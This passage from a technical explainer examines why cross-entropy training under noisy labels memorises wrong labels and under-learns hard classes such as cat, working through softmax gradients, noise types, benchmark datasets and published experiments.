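# Why cross-entropy overfits easy classes and under-learns hard classes when labels are noisy

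## Classifiers, cross-entropy and wrong labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Neural networks learn this task from training examples, each an input paired with a label. Some of these labels are usually wrong, a problem called label noise. The errors come from annotators who misjudge an image, software that guesses labels from nearby text, and, more recently, language models used to generate labels. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. In datasets collected cheaply from the web, the share can exceed a third.

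Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy, a loss function that measures how badly a prediction fits its label. In 2019 Wang, Ma and colleagues reported in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* that when some labels are wrong, the network overfits some classes but never learns others properly, even from correctly labelled examples. Overfitting means that the network fits the errors along with the truth and loses accuracy on new inputs. Researchers had long held that wrong labels harm all classes alike in this way.

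### From scores to a loss

For each input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, which can be any positive or negative number. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

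Suppose a network with three classes (cat, dog and truck) receives a photograph of a cat and produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Softmax therefore gives about 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck.

To compare this prediction with a label, the training program writes the label as a list of the same length, with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. For "cat" the list is (1, 0, 0). This is a one-hot label. Cross-entropy multiplies the logarithm of each predicted probability by the matching entry of the label, adds up the products and flips the sign. Every class with a 0 drops out, and one term remains:

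cross-entropy = −log p

where p is the labelled-class probability, the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. For the cat photograph the loss is −log 0.705, or 0.35 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the model gave "cat" a probability of 1. As p falls towards zero the loss grows without limit, to 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. Training averages the loss over the examples and changes the network's weights in many small steps, each of which aims to bring the average down.

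The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the label, whether or not the label is correct. If the same photograph is labelled "dog", p becomes 0.259 and the loss 1.35; with the label "truck", the loss is 3.35. The network's prediction is still correct, but it can reduce the loss on this example only by raising the probability of the wrong class, which generally lowers that of the right one. The loss from a wrong label also grows as the network improves. Once the network has learned cats well enough to give "dog" a probability of only 0.015 for this photograph, the label "dog" produces a loss of 4.2.

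### Three kinds of label noise

The noise rate, η, is the share of labels that are wrong. A clean example is one whose given label is right. In most experiments, researchers start from a dataset with good labels and corrupt some of them by a known rule, so that they can tell which examples are clean. They often write the rule as a noise transition matrix T, where the entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i is given label j, so each row adds up to 1.

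Under **uniform noise**, all mistakes are equally likely. With K classes, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and moves to each of the other classes with probability η/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a truck keeps the label "truck" 60% of the time and becomes a frog, a ship or any other given class 4.4% of the time. The true label stays the most common one for its class until η reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Experiments with 80% noise therefore still make sense, because the right label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one 8.9%. Uniform noise is easy to analyse but not much like human error. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, liken it to annotators who assign random labels out of malice.

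**Class-dependent noise** sends wrong labels mostly to particular classes. Most image experiments use a rule that Patrini, Rozza and colleagues introduced in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) to mimic mistakes between similar classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rule relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) lists only one paper that departs from these flips on CIFAR-10, but there are probably more, since Wei and colleagues describe another rule as widely adopted, which relabels examples from each class as the next class in the list.

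Patrini and colleagues give the noise rate as the probability that a label in an affected class is flipped. Only five of the ten classes are affected, so a rate of 40% leaves about 20% of all labels wrong. The flips also unbalance the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but at a rate of 40% about 7,000 images are labeled "automobile", 2,000 of them trucks, and only 3,000 are labeled "truck". The "cat" and "dog" labels stay at 5,000 each because cats and dogs are flipped into each other. Above 50%, most cats are labeled "dog", and the most common label for each affected class is wrong. When Patrini and colleagues set the rate at 60%, the accuracy of a 14-layer network trained with plain cross-entropy fell from 87.8% to 57.6%.

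**Example-dependent noise**, usually called instance-dependent noise, varies with the individual input as well as its class. For example, a blurry photograph of a truck may be mislabelled more often than a clear one. The probability of a given label depends on both the input x and the true class y, so no single matrix T describes the whole dataset. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) describes an example in photographs from online shops, where sellers had listed some hoodies as windbreakers or jackets, and the mislabelled hoodies looked like one another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) creates such noise deliberately by degrading images and having a group of classifiers label them. Lowering the contrast of one photograph of a dog removes the fur and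 snout until only a silhouette is left, and the most plausible label becomes "cat".

Human labelling errors show features of all three kinds of noise. Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. Most wrong labels went to one or a few similar classes, and the rest were spread fairly evenly across the others. Truck and automobile were confused most often. The workers also chose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer", which matches the directions of the flips that Patrini and colleagues had chosen by hand. The standard flips therefore roughly match how people confuse these classes, but they ignore differences between images of the same class. Under class-dependent noise, a sharp photograph of a truck is as likely to get a wrong label as a poor one, whereas Wei and colleagues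 found that human errors depend on the image.

### The datasets

A handful of image collections recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Origin of the wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | researchers add them | as chosen |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | researchers add them | as chosen |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | 10 | paid annotators | 9% to 40% |
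| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | 100 | paid annotators | 40% |
| WebVision | 2.4 million | 1,000 | image search queries | about 20% to 34% |
| Clothing1M | 1 million | 14 | sellers' descriptions | about 38.5% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images 32 pixels square. The CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Papers often number them in that order from 0, so class 3 is cat and class 6 is frog. Krizhevsky writes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the classes do not overlap, because "truck" covers only big trucks and pickups belong to neither "truck" nor "automobile". Labelling a truck "automobile" is therefore clearly an error. CIFAR-100 has just 500 training images per class, and its classes fall into 20 groups of five, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100 usually moves labels within a group. Both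 datasets are old and tiny by present standards, but they remain common benchmarks. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) compares losses on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network, the same depth that Wang and colleagues used in 2019.

The "N" datasets are human relabellings by Wei and colleagues. CIFAR-10N comes in several versions because each image has three human labels. Taking the majority of the three leaves 9% of the labels wrong, using a single worker's label leaves about 18% wrong, and picking a wrong label wherever any worker gave one raises the rate to 40%. People made the mistakes in that last version, but the selection rule artificially inflates their number.

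The label errors in WebVision and Clothing1M were not added for an experiment. To build WebVision, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, searched Google and Flickr for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for image recognition, and labelled each image with the query that returned it. They then had three people check each of 200,000 images. In about 20% of cases none of the three accepted the label, and in 66% at least two did. The pass rate varied widely between classes, from 199 of 200 images for "tractor" to only 24 of 200 for "lighter". An image that fails the check may not belong to any of the other 999 classes either. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) calls this open-set noise, and the definitions of uniform and class-dependent noise above do not cover it.

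Xiao and colleagues built the Clothing1M dataset by collecting a million pictures from shopping websites and labelling each one by the keywords in the seller's text. They discarded any picture whose text mentioned more than one of the 14 garment classes. They checked a portion by hand and found that 61.54% of the labels were right. Some pairs of classes, such as knitwear and sweater, are mixed up very often.

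Test labels are kept clean so that a network gets no credit for reproducing errors in the training labels. On the CIFAR datasets, researchers corrupt only the training labels, while WebVision and Clothing1M come with separate test sets of 50,000 and 10,526 images that people have checked. Even test sets treated as clean contain some errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, and 6% in ImageNet's validation set. The same study found that correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so comparisons between losses on CIFAR-10 are probably still valid.

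### Three meanings of "symmetric"

The original papers use the word "symmetric" in three unrelated senses, sometimes within a single section, as in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023).

Uniform noise is also called symmetric noise, and class-dependent noise is also called asymmetric noise. "Uniform" is the safer term because "symmetric" also describes some loss functions.

A loss is symmetric if its values over all the possible labels add up to the same total for every prediction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for both the noise and the loss, and their main theorem links the two. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. For the cat photograph, its values under the three labels were 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35, which add up to 5.05, whereas a prediction of one third for each class gives 3 × 1.10, or 3.30.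 Mean absolute error (MAE), which equals 2(1 − p) for a one-hot label, is symmetric. With three classes its total is always 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues proposed symmetric cross-entropy as a remedy. It adds to cross-entropy a second term that swaps the label and the prediction, hence the name "symmetric". The combined loss is not a symmetric loss, because its ordinary cross-entropy term does not satisfy the symmetry condition.

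Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that a loss can also be symmetric between classes, meaning that renaming the classes changes nothing, and cross-entropy is symmetric in this sense. The term "asymmetric loss" refers to a separate family of losses designed to tolerate noise as long as clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones, not to every loss that fails the constant-total condition.

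## How cross-entropy comes to memorise mislabelled examples

The better a network recognises cats, the larger its loss on a cat photograph labelled "dog". However, training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its size. At each step, the training algorithm, gradient descent, computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for a single example explains most of how cross-entropy leads a network to memorise wrong labels.

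### Prediction minus label

Substituting the softmax formula into cross-entropy splits the loss into two terms:

−log p = −(logit of the labelled class) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term has slope −1 in the logit of the labelled class and 0 in all the others. The second has slope exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) in logit k, which is the softmax probability pₖ again. Adding the two gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is the entry of the one-hot label for class k. The gradient is the prediction minus the label.

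The model gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck. With the label "cat", the gradient is (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035). Gradient descent moves the opposite way, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. With the label "dog", the gradient becomes (0.705, −0.741, 0.035). The step now raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit, and both changes are more than twice as large as with the correct label.

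Backpropagation computes the gradient for the network's weights by multiplying the vector of prediction minus label by a matrix that describes how each weight affects each logit. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) points out that this matrix does not depend on the label, so a wrong label affects training only through the prediction-minus-label term.

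### The weight of an example

The example weight is the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit. For any loss L that depends only on p, this equals |dL/dp| · p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the derivative of p with respect to that logit under softmax.

example weight = |dL/dp| · p(1 − p)

The other logits fall by the same total amount, divided among them in proportion to their probabilities. All losses of this form therefore move an example's logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change.

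For cross-entropy, dL/dp is −1/p. Multiplying by the softmax derivative, p(1 − p), cancels the p and leaves a weight of **1 − p**. The slope 1/p grows without limit as p approaches 0, but softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1 in size. As p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss keeps rising, but the weight only increases from 0.99 to 0.999. A wrong label therefore does its damage by keeping a weight close to the maximum for as long as the network gives it a low probability, not by producing one very large gradient.

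Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, prove that an example's gradient with respect to all the network's weights is 1 − p times the gradient of the gap between the labelled class's logit and a weighted average of the other logits. As the network fits a label, 1 − p shrinks, so the gradient shrinks too.

With clean labels this weighting is useful. An example with p = 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on the photographs that the network still gets wrong. With noisy labels, a low p can also mean that the label is wrong. A correctly labelled truck photographed from an odd angle may have p = 0.05, and so may an unmistakable truck labelled "frog", so cross-entropy gives both a weight of 0.95. As the network improves, the weight falls for the odd photograph and rises for the mislabelled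 one.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in ten classes, and uniform noise has made 400 of the labels wrong. An untrained network gives every class a probability p of about 0.1, so every example starts with a weight of about 0.9. Suppose that later in training, p for the given label has risen to 0.9 on clean examples and fallen to 0.02 on mislabelled ones.

| Stage | Clean: weight each | Clean: total of 600 | Mislabelled: weight each | Mislabelled: total of 400 |
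|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 540 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Later | 0.1 | 60 | 0.98 | 392 |

At the start of training, the clean examples outweigh the mislabelled ones by 1.5 to 1, and their real advantage is larger because the wrong labels also conflict with one another. Of the 100 trucks in the set, 60 have the label "truck" and about 4.4 have each of the other nine labels. The 60 clean trucks push the truck logit up by 0.9 each, and the other 40 push it down by 0.1 each, for a net push of +50. The trucks labelled "frog" push the frog logit up by a total of 4, but the remaining trucks push it down by 9.6. The same happens to every other class except truck, so the network learns to classify the trucks correctly, including the mislabelled ones.

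Later in training, the mislabelled 40% of examples supply about 6.5 times the total push of the clean 60%. In this example, if the mislabelled examples have p = 0.02, their total overtakes the clean total once the clean examples pass p = 0.35. This happens well before the network has memorised anything, so the totals alone cannot predict when memorisation begins.

Memorisation also depends on whether the network can tell the mislabelled trucks from the rest. If it had to give all trucks the same prediction, it would settle at 0.6 for truck and 0.044 for each other class, where the gradients from the different labels cancel. It would still classify trucks correctly, but its average loss on them would remain at 1.55. To reduce the loss further, the network has to use details that distinguish individual photographs, such as a patch of background that appears in only one of them. A large enough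 network can do this for every photograph, and the cross-entropy gradient keeps driving it to do so until the loss is close to zero.

### The early-learning theorem

Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence, from learning the true pattern to memorising the errors, occurs even in a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input's numbers. Their data were n points in d dimensions, drawn from two clouds, one for each class. Each cloud is Gaussian, so its points scatter around its centre in a bell curve with spread σ in every direction. The centres are v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. The best possible classifier uses only a point's position along v. They then flipped a random share η of the labels and trained the classifier by gradient descent on cross-entropy, starting from random weights.

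The theorem has two conditions. The spread σ must be smaller than a constant that depends on the noise rate, and d/n must lie between 1 − η and 1. With 10,000 points and 20% wrong labels, for example, the points need between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as n and d grow, there is a time T such that:

- Until T, every update points substantially along v. The classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled points, scored against their true classes, rises from about 50% at the start to more than 99.99% at T.
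- Between the start and T, the average squared size of the prediction-minus-label term falls for clean points and rises for mislabelled ones.
- As training continues without end, the classifier comes to fit every label in the dataset, including the wrong ones.

The proof of early learning resembles the truck example. At the start all points have nearly the same weight, so the first updates follow the plain average of the points, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. Along v, clean points contribute +1 on average and mislabelled points −1, so at noise rate η the average is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. This is 0.6 at 20% noise and positive at any noise rate below one half. In the other directions the points scatter randomly and mostly cancel.

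A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can memorise mislabelled examples when some flat boundary through the origin fits all the labels, including the wrong ones. Such a boundary can split n points into two groups in only some of the 2ⁿ possible ways, but the number of achievable splits grows with the dimension d. If the expected number of wrong labels, ηn, is greater than n − d, or equivalently d/n > 1 − η, the random errors almost always produce an achievable split. Gradient descent on cross-entropy then eventually finds a boundary that fits every label. A point on the wrong side of the boundary for its label has a predicted probability p below 0.5 for that label, and so a weight 1 − p above 0.5 in the gradient, and training keeps moving the boundary while any such points remain.

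The theorem's full proof assumes that at most 25% of labels are wrong, although Liu and colleagues describe the extension to higher rates as straightforward. The theorem guarantees that the classifier eventually memorises the wrong labels, but it does not establish how badly the classifier then does on new inputs. Because the two clouds are mirror images of each other, the result also cannot explain why one class would suffer more than another.

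Liu and colleagues also found the same behaviour in experiments. They trained a linear classifier on 50 simulated points in 100 dimensions with 40% of the labels flipped. The classifier went through both phases even though d/n was 2, which is outside the theorem's range. They then trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. For a while the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to predicting their wrong labels. In both models, the prediction-minus-label terms were larger for clean examples early in training and larger for mislabelled examples afterwards.

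An intervention by Liu and colleagues supports the causal account. They added a loss term, based on a running average of the network's earlier predictions, that stops the clean examples' gradients from fading and cancels much of the gradient from the mislabelled ones. With this term, ResNet-34 no longer memorised the wrong labels and reached 89.2% test accuracy at 40% uniform noise. Plain cross-entropy reached 81.9% with the same architecture, a figure Liu and colleagues took from Zhang and Sabuncu.

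### Why clean examples reinforce one another

A deep network has no single known direction like v, but researchers can measure how far the gradients of different examples agree. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each of m examples and compare the length of the average gradient with the lengths of the individual ones:

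α = |average of gᵢ|² / average of |gᵢ|²

α is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and 1/m if they are all perpendicular, so that a step for one example does nothing for the others. Multiplying α by m estimates how many examples, including itself, one example helps at each step.

In one illustration, four training examples share one feature and each also has a feature of its own. The four gradients add up on the shared feature, so its update is four times as large as that of any private feature, and each example helps 2.5 examples on average. Gradient descent therefore fits common patterns faster than individual peculiarities.

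To test this in a real network, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, a gradient step on one example also lowered the loss on about 20 others while the overall loss was falling, and on about 40 at the peak. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, the number usually stayed below 5. They then gave random labels to half of the training images. Nearly all of those labels were wrong, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The gradients of the correctly labelled images were more closely aligned with one another than those of the mislabelled images, and the network learned the correctly labelled images much sooner.

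This is a correlation. To test whether the weakly supported directions cause memorisation, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomising between 25% and 100% of the labels. For each weight, they clipped the most extreme values among the 100 gradients in a batch, so that no single example could move that weight far. When they clipped the eight largest and eight smallest values, training accuracy stayed below the level that fitting only the correct labels would give. Clipping also affected learning from correct labels, though less, and with strong clipping the training accuracy sometimes fell partway through training.

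In the first few training steps, the agreement measure is high even for random images, because all of them move the network away from a poor starting point. The measure also averages over the whole network, which can hide what individual layers do. AlexNet, an older image network, reached a value of 40 on random images, and the expected difference appeared only when its layers were measured separately, with agreement close to the minimum in the first layer.

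### How far pretrained networks memorise

The experiments of 2020 and 2022 trained networks from scratch, but most practitioners now take a network that has already learned general features from a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own labels. Li and colleagues found that these pretrained networks also memorise wrong labels, at least if training continues long enough. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a small vision transformer (ViT-S) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T), for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) with plain cross-entropy. They ran every setting five times, with synthetic noise and with the human errors of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. At the end, the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels.

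The vision transformer's results show both phases. On a sample of CIFAR-10N in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong, its predictions differed from the labels in 39.5% of cases after two epochs and in only 0.6% after 40. The match between 39.4% and 39.5% does not prove that the predictions differed mainly on the mislabelled examples, but the losses suggest that they did. After two epochs, a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. After 40 epochs, this figure had dropped to 76%, where chance is 50%.

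Memorising wrong labels lowered the vision transformer's test accuracy from 98.4% with the clean CIFAR-10 labels to 90.6% with 20% uniform noise, 72.1% with the noisiest human labels and 48.1% with 60% uniform noise. In the last case, Li and colleagues used the trained network's gradients to find and remove suspicious examples, then trained again. They removed 56% of the training set, and 99.5% of the removed examples were mislabelled. Accuracy rose to 94.7%, compared with 49.9% when they removed the same number of random examples. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the wrong labels, not from having fewer correct ones.

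Their method for finding wrong labels also gives evidence about how the network memorises them. It divides out the size of each gradient, and with it the factor 1 − p, and uses only which network weights the gradient affects. After 40 epochs, this pattern still separated wrong labels from right ones 96.5% of the time on the noisiest human labels. The network fits a cat labelled "dog", but the cat's gradient still differs from a real dog's. This is consistent with the network fitting wrong labels through features that the labelled class does not share.

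### When wrong labels agree

The truck example assumed uniform noise, which scatters the wrong labels over nine classes. If class-dependent noise instead relabels 40 of the 100 trucks as "automobile", all 40 push up the automobile logit. At the start of training, the truck logit still receives a net push of +50, but the automobile logit now receives +30 and the other eight receive −10 each. The truck logit therefore leads by a much smaller margin, and early training no longer lowers the logit of the wrong label.

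Li and colleagues measured the difference on photographs of 1,000 plant and animal species, with 40% of the labels wrong. The wrong labels named random species in one version and related species in the other. The table gives the share of wrong labels that the vision transformer predicted at each stage.

| Epoch | Uniform noise | Class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 59.6% |
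| 10 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

Under uniform noise, the network fitted almost none of the wrong labels in the first five epochs, then nearly all of them in the next five. Under class-dependent noise, there was no comparable early phase in which it fitted few of the wrong labels. Some of the 22.6% may be ordinary confusion between similar species, which a half-trained network would show even with perfect labels. That overlap is part of the problem, because early predictions do not reveal labelling errors that match the network's own mistakes. The timing will also vary with settings such as the learning-rate schedule.

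Memorisation does not always happen. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, with 40% of the labels wrong. In three of five runs, the model did not fit the wrong labels.

### When wrong labels come first

The strongest challenge to the usual order comes from Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones. With full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. This held for four optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates, and the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong.

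Liu and Lu's explanation starts from the fact that each update affects both clean and mislabelled examples. At the start of training, the gradients of the two groups partly conflict, but the combined update still lowers the loss of both. Liu and Lu calculate that the loss falls more per example for the mislabelled group. They argue that the effect should weaken with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and fitting those in one batch does not help fit those in the next.

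The task probably matters more. In a photograph dataset, trucks look alike, so the gradients of correctly labelled trucks point in similar directions from early in training. In modular addition, the network receives each number as a separate symbol, and neighbouring sums have different answers. Until the network has learned the arithmetic rule, the correct answers are almost as arbitrary to it as the wrong ones, so correctly labelled examples can do little to reinforce one another. Liu and Lu's networks did learn the rule, but typically long after they had fitted the training set.

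Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, which would make it more general. With 5% of the labels wrong, their network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the correct ones after one full-batch epoch, which is a single update. After the second, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. These numbers are weak evidence of memorisation, because chance nearly reproduces them. A network that predicts the true digit 2.9% of the time predicts one of the other nine 97.1% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine, it will match about 10.8% of them without having learned them. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch. The result on modular addition is therefore much better supported than its extension to images.

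The arithmetic experiments also show what happens inside a network that has memorised wrong answers. Because known solutions to modular addition have a wave-like form, Liu and Lu could filter the network by keeping only the dominant frequency of each hidden unit. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the full network performed poorly on new sums, while the filtered version was almost perfect. The discarded part held most of the memorised answers. The network had learned the correct rule, and the main effect of fitting the wrong answers was to hide that rule in the output. This filtering requires knowing the form of the solution in advance, which is possible for modular addition but not for photographs.

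## What was measured class by class

Most memorisation experiments report a single accuracy for the whole test set, but Wang and colleagues plotted test accuracy separately for each class. Those plots are the main evidence for the claim that cross-entropy overfits easy classes and under-learns hard ones.

### The 2019 experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, once with clean labels and once with 40% uniform label noise. Each run lasted 120 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and was divided by 10 after epoch 40 and again after epoch 80. They compared the classes at epochs 10, 50 and 100, identifying them only by number. Their hard classes are 2 (bird), 3 (cat), 4 (deer) and 5 (dog), and the two easy classes they single out are 1 (automobile) and 6 (frog).

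At epoch 10, accuracy differed widely between classes whether the labels were clean or noisy. The classes had fairly even accuracy by epoch 100 with clean labels, but the differences stayed wide with noisy labels, where cat ended at about 60% and frog above 90%. Bird and cat finished up to 20 points below their accuracy in the clean-label run. Automobile and frog did much better but lost accuracy between epochs 50 and 100, which Wang and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the wrong labels.

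The "fairly even" accuracies with clean labels still varied by class. If accuracy on cats ended near 60% with noisy labels, no more than 20 points below its clean-label level, then the clean-label network classified at most about 80% of cats correctly. Its average over all classes was probably close to 89%, which the same architecture reached on clean labels in the paper's main comparison. Cats were therefore already hard with clean labels, and the noise widened the gap.

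Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy for overfitting. It lowers the one-hot target for the labelled class to slightly less than 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. The hard classes still lagged far behind. In the main comparison, label smoothing reached an overall accuracy of 78.4% at 40% uniform noise, against 78.7% for plain cross-entropy. Those runs used a learning rate ten times higher and a stronger penalty on large weights than the runs in the class plots, so the numbers do not correspond exactly.

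### Confidence, true positives and feature plots

Low test accuracy on cats could mean that the network never learned to recognise them, or that it did and then became less accurate on them by memorising wrong labels. Wang and colleagues offer further evidence for the first explanation.

Wang and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over the training images of cats whose labels were still correct. "Cat" received only about 0.5, and the other classes received 0.05 to 0.1 each. They regard these leftover probabilities as high and as a sign of insufficient learning, but nine classes that share the remaining 0.5 must average 0.056. The 0.5 for "cat" should also be compared with 0.6 rather than 1, because a network that could not single out the mislabelled photographs settled at 0.6 in the truck example, which had the same noise rate. By that standard, 0.5 is only a little low. They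 show these probabilities for cats alone, so it is unclear how far ahead frogs were.

A network that has memorised its training set gives correctly labelled training images a probability close to 1. The reading for cats was lower, so the network had not finished fitting the cat images when Wang and colleagues measured it.

They also counted each class's true positives, the images that the network assigns to the class and that belong to it. The maximum is 5,000, the number of training images in each class. Bird and cat had fewer true positives than the easy classes throughout the intermediate stages of training. This count cannot distinguish between the two readings, because a network that memorises the label "frog" for a photograph of a cat also has one fewer true positive for cat. If it memorised every wrong label, each class would end up with about 3,000 true positives.

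Wang and colleagues also plotted the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that similar points tend to sit together. With clean labels, cats formed a cluster close to those of similar classes. With 40% noise, the cats scattered among other classes with no visible cluster, even though 60% of their labels were right. This shows that the network represented cats poorly, but memorising the wrong labels would also move cats towards the classes those labels name.

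### Whether under-learning costs more than overfitting

Wang and colleagues conclude that under-learning of hard classes is a major cause of the overall loss of accuracy, because the fall they attribute to overfitting is relatively small. The class accuracies support part of this. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set. Frog still ended above 90%, so its late fall was less than 10 points and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. A 20-point shortfall in both bird and cat lowers it by four points.

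In the main comparison, 40% uniform noise lowered overall accuracy by 10.6 points, from 89.3% to 78.7%. If bird and cat account for four of those points, accuracy on the other eight classes fell by an average of about 8 points. Unless deer and dog did nearly as badly as cat, much of the drop came from outside the hard classes. This is a rough estimate, because the training settings differ.

The bigger weakness is the definition of overfitting as a drop in test accuracy after epoch 50. The first cut in the learning rate came at epoch 40, and smaller steps usually make it easier for a network to fit individual examples, so some memorisation may have happened before the first of the two readings. Memorisation may also have held back the hard classes without a visible drop, if their accuracy was still rising for other reasons.

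With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error from sampling is about 1.5 points at 60% accuracy and about one point at 90%. A 20-point gap is far larger than sampling error would produce, but a drop of two or three points in a single run would be less certain. Wang and colleagues do not state the size of the drops for automobile and frog.

Because the noise was uniform, differences in how many labels were wrong, or in which classes they were changed to, cannot explain why cats did worse than frogs. The same network reached about 75% accuracy on its worst class when trained with symmetric cross-entropy, so the noisy labels contained more information about the hard classes than the network learned with cross-entropy. The pattern also appeared at 60% noise, but all the class plots come from one eight-layer network trained on one ten-class dataset.

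### Counting the memorised labels

A more direct test is to count how many wrong labels the network predicts, as Li and colleagues did for pretrained networks. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) does this for fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons) with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, the networks had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels. They still predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at 20% noise and 83% at 80% noise. After 200 epochs, they had fitted 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then declined as the networks fitted more of the wrong labels.

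A fall in test accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign of memorisation for a dataset as a whole. But the counts pool all the classes, so they cannot show whether a network memorises mislabelled frogs before mislabelled cats. Wang and colleagues could have counted each class separately, because their noise was synthetic.

The closest work to such a count concerns human errors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares the probability that a network predicts an image's label when that image is in the training set and when it is left out. If the probability is high only when the image is included, the network has memorised the label. For some wrong labels from human annotators, the probability was above 0.6 in both cases, so the network had learned the error from other images. A count of memorised labels would miss these errors. They were more common among human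 errors than among synthetic class-dependent ones, and they formed clusters within the correct class, most visibly for deer and cat, two of the classes that were hard in 2019. The clusters do not show how often this happens in each class, however, and uniform noise would rarely produce them because its errors follow no pattern.

### Other networks and other kinds of noise

Few researchers have published class-by-class results for cross-entropy under label noise, and the closest studies measure something other than the accuracy plotted in the 2019 curves.

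Laakom, Bu and Gabbouj (2024), in *Class-wise Generalization Error*, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. For each class they measured the gap between test error and training error, averaged over dozens of runs. With clean labels, the gap for cats was consistently about four times the gap for trucks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the gaps differed more between classes, and some were up to eight times as large as others. Trucks now had a larger gap than cats, and the truck gap grew as the training set grew.

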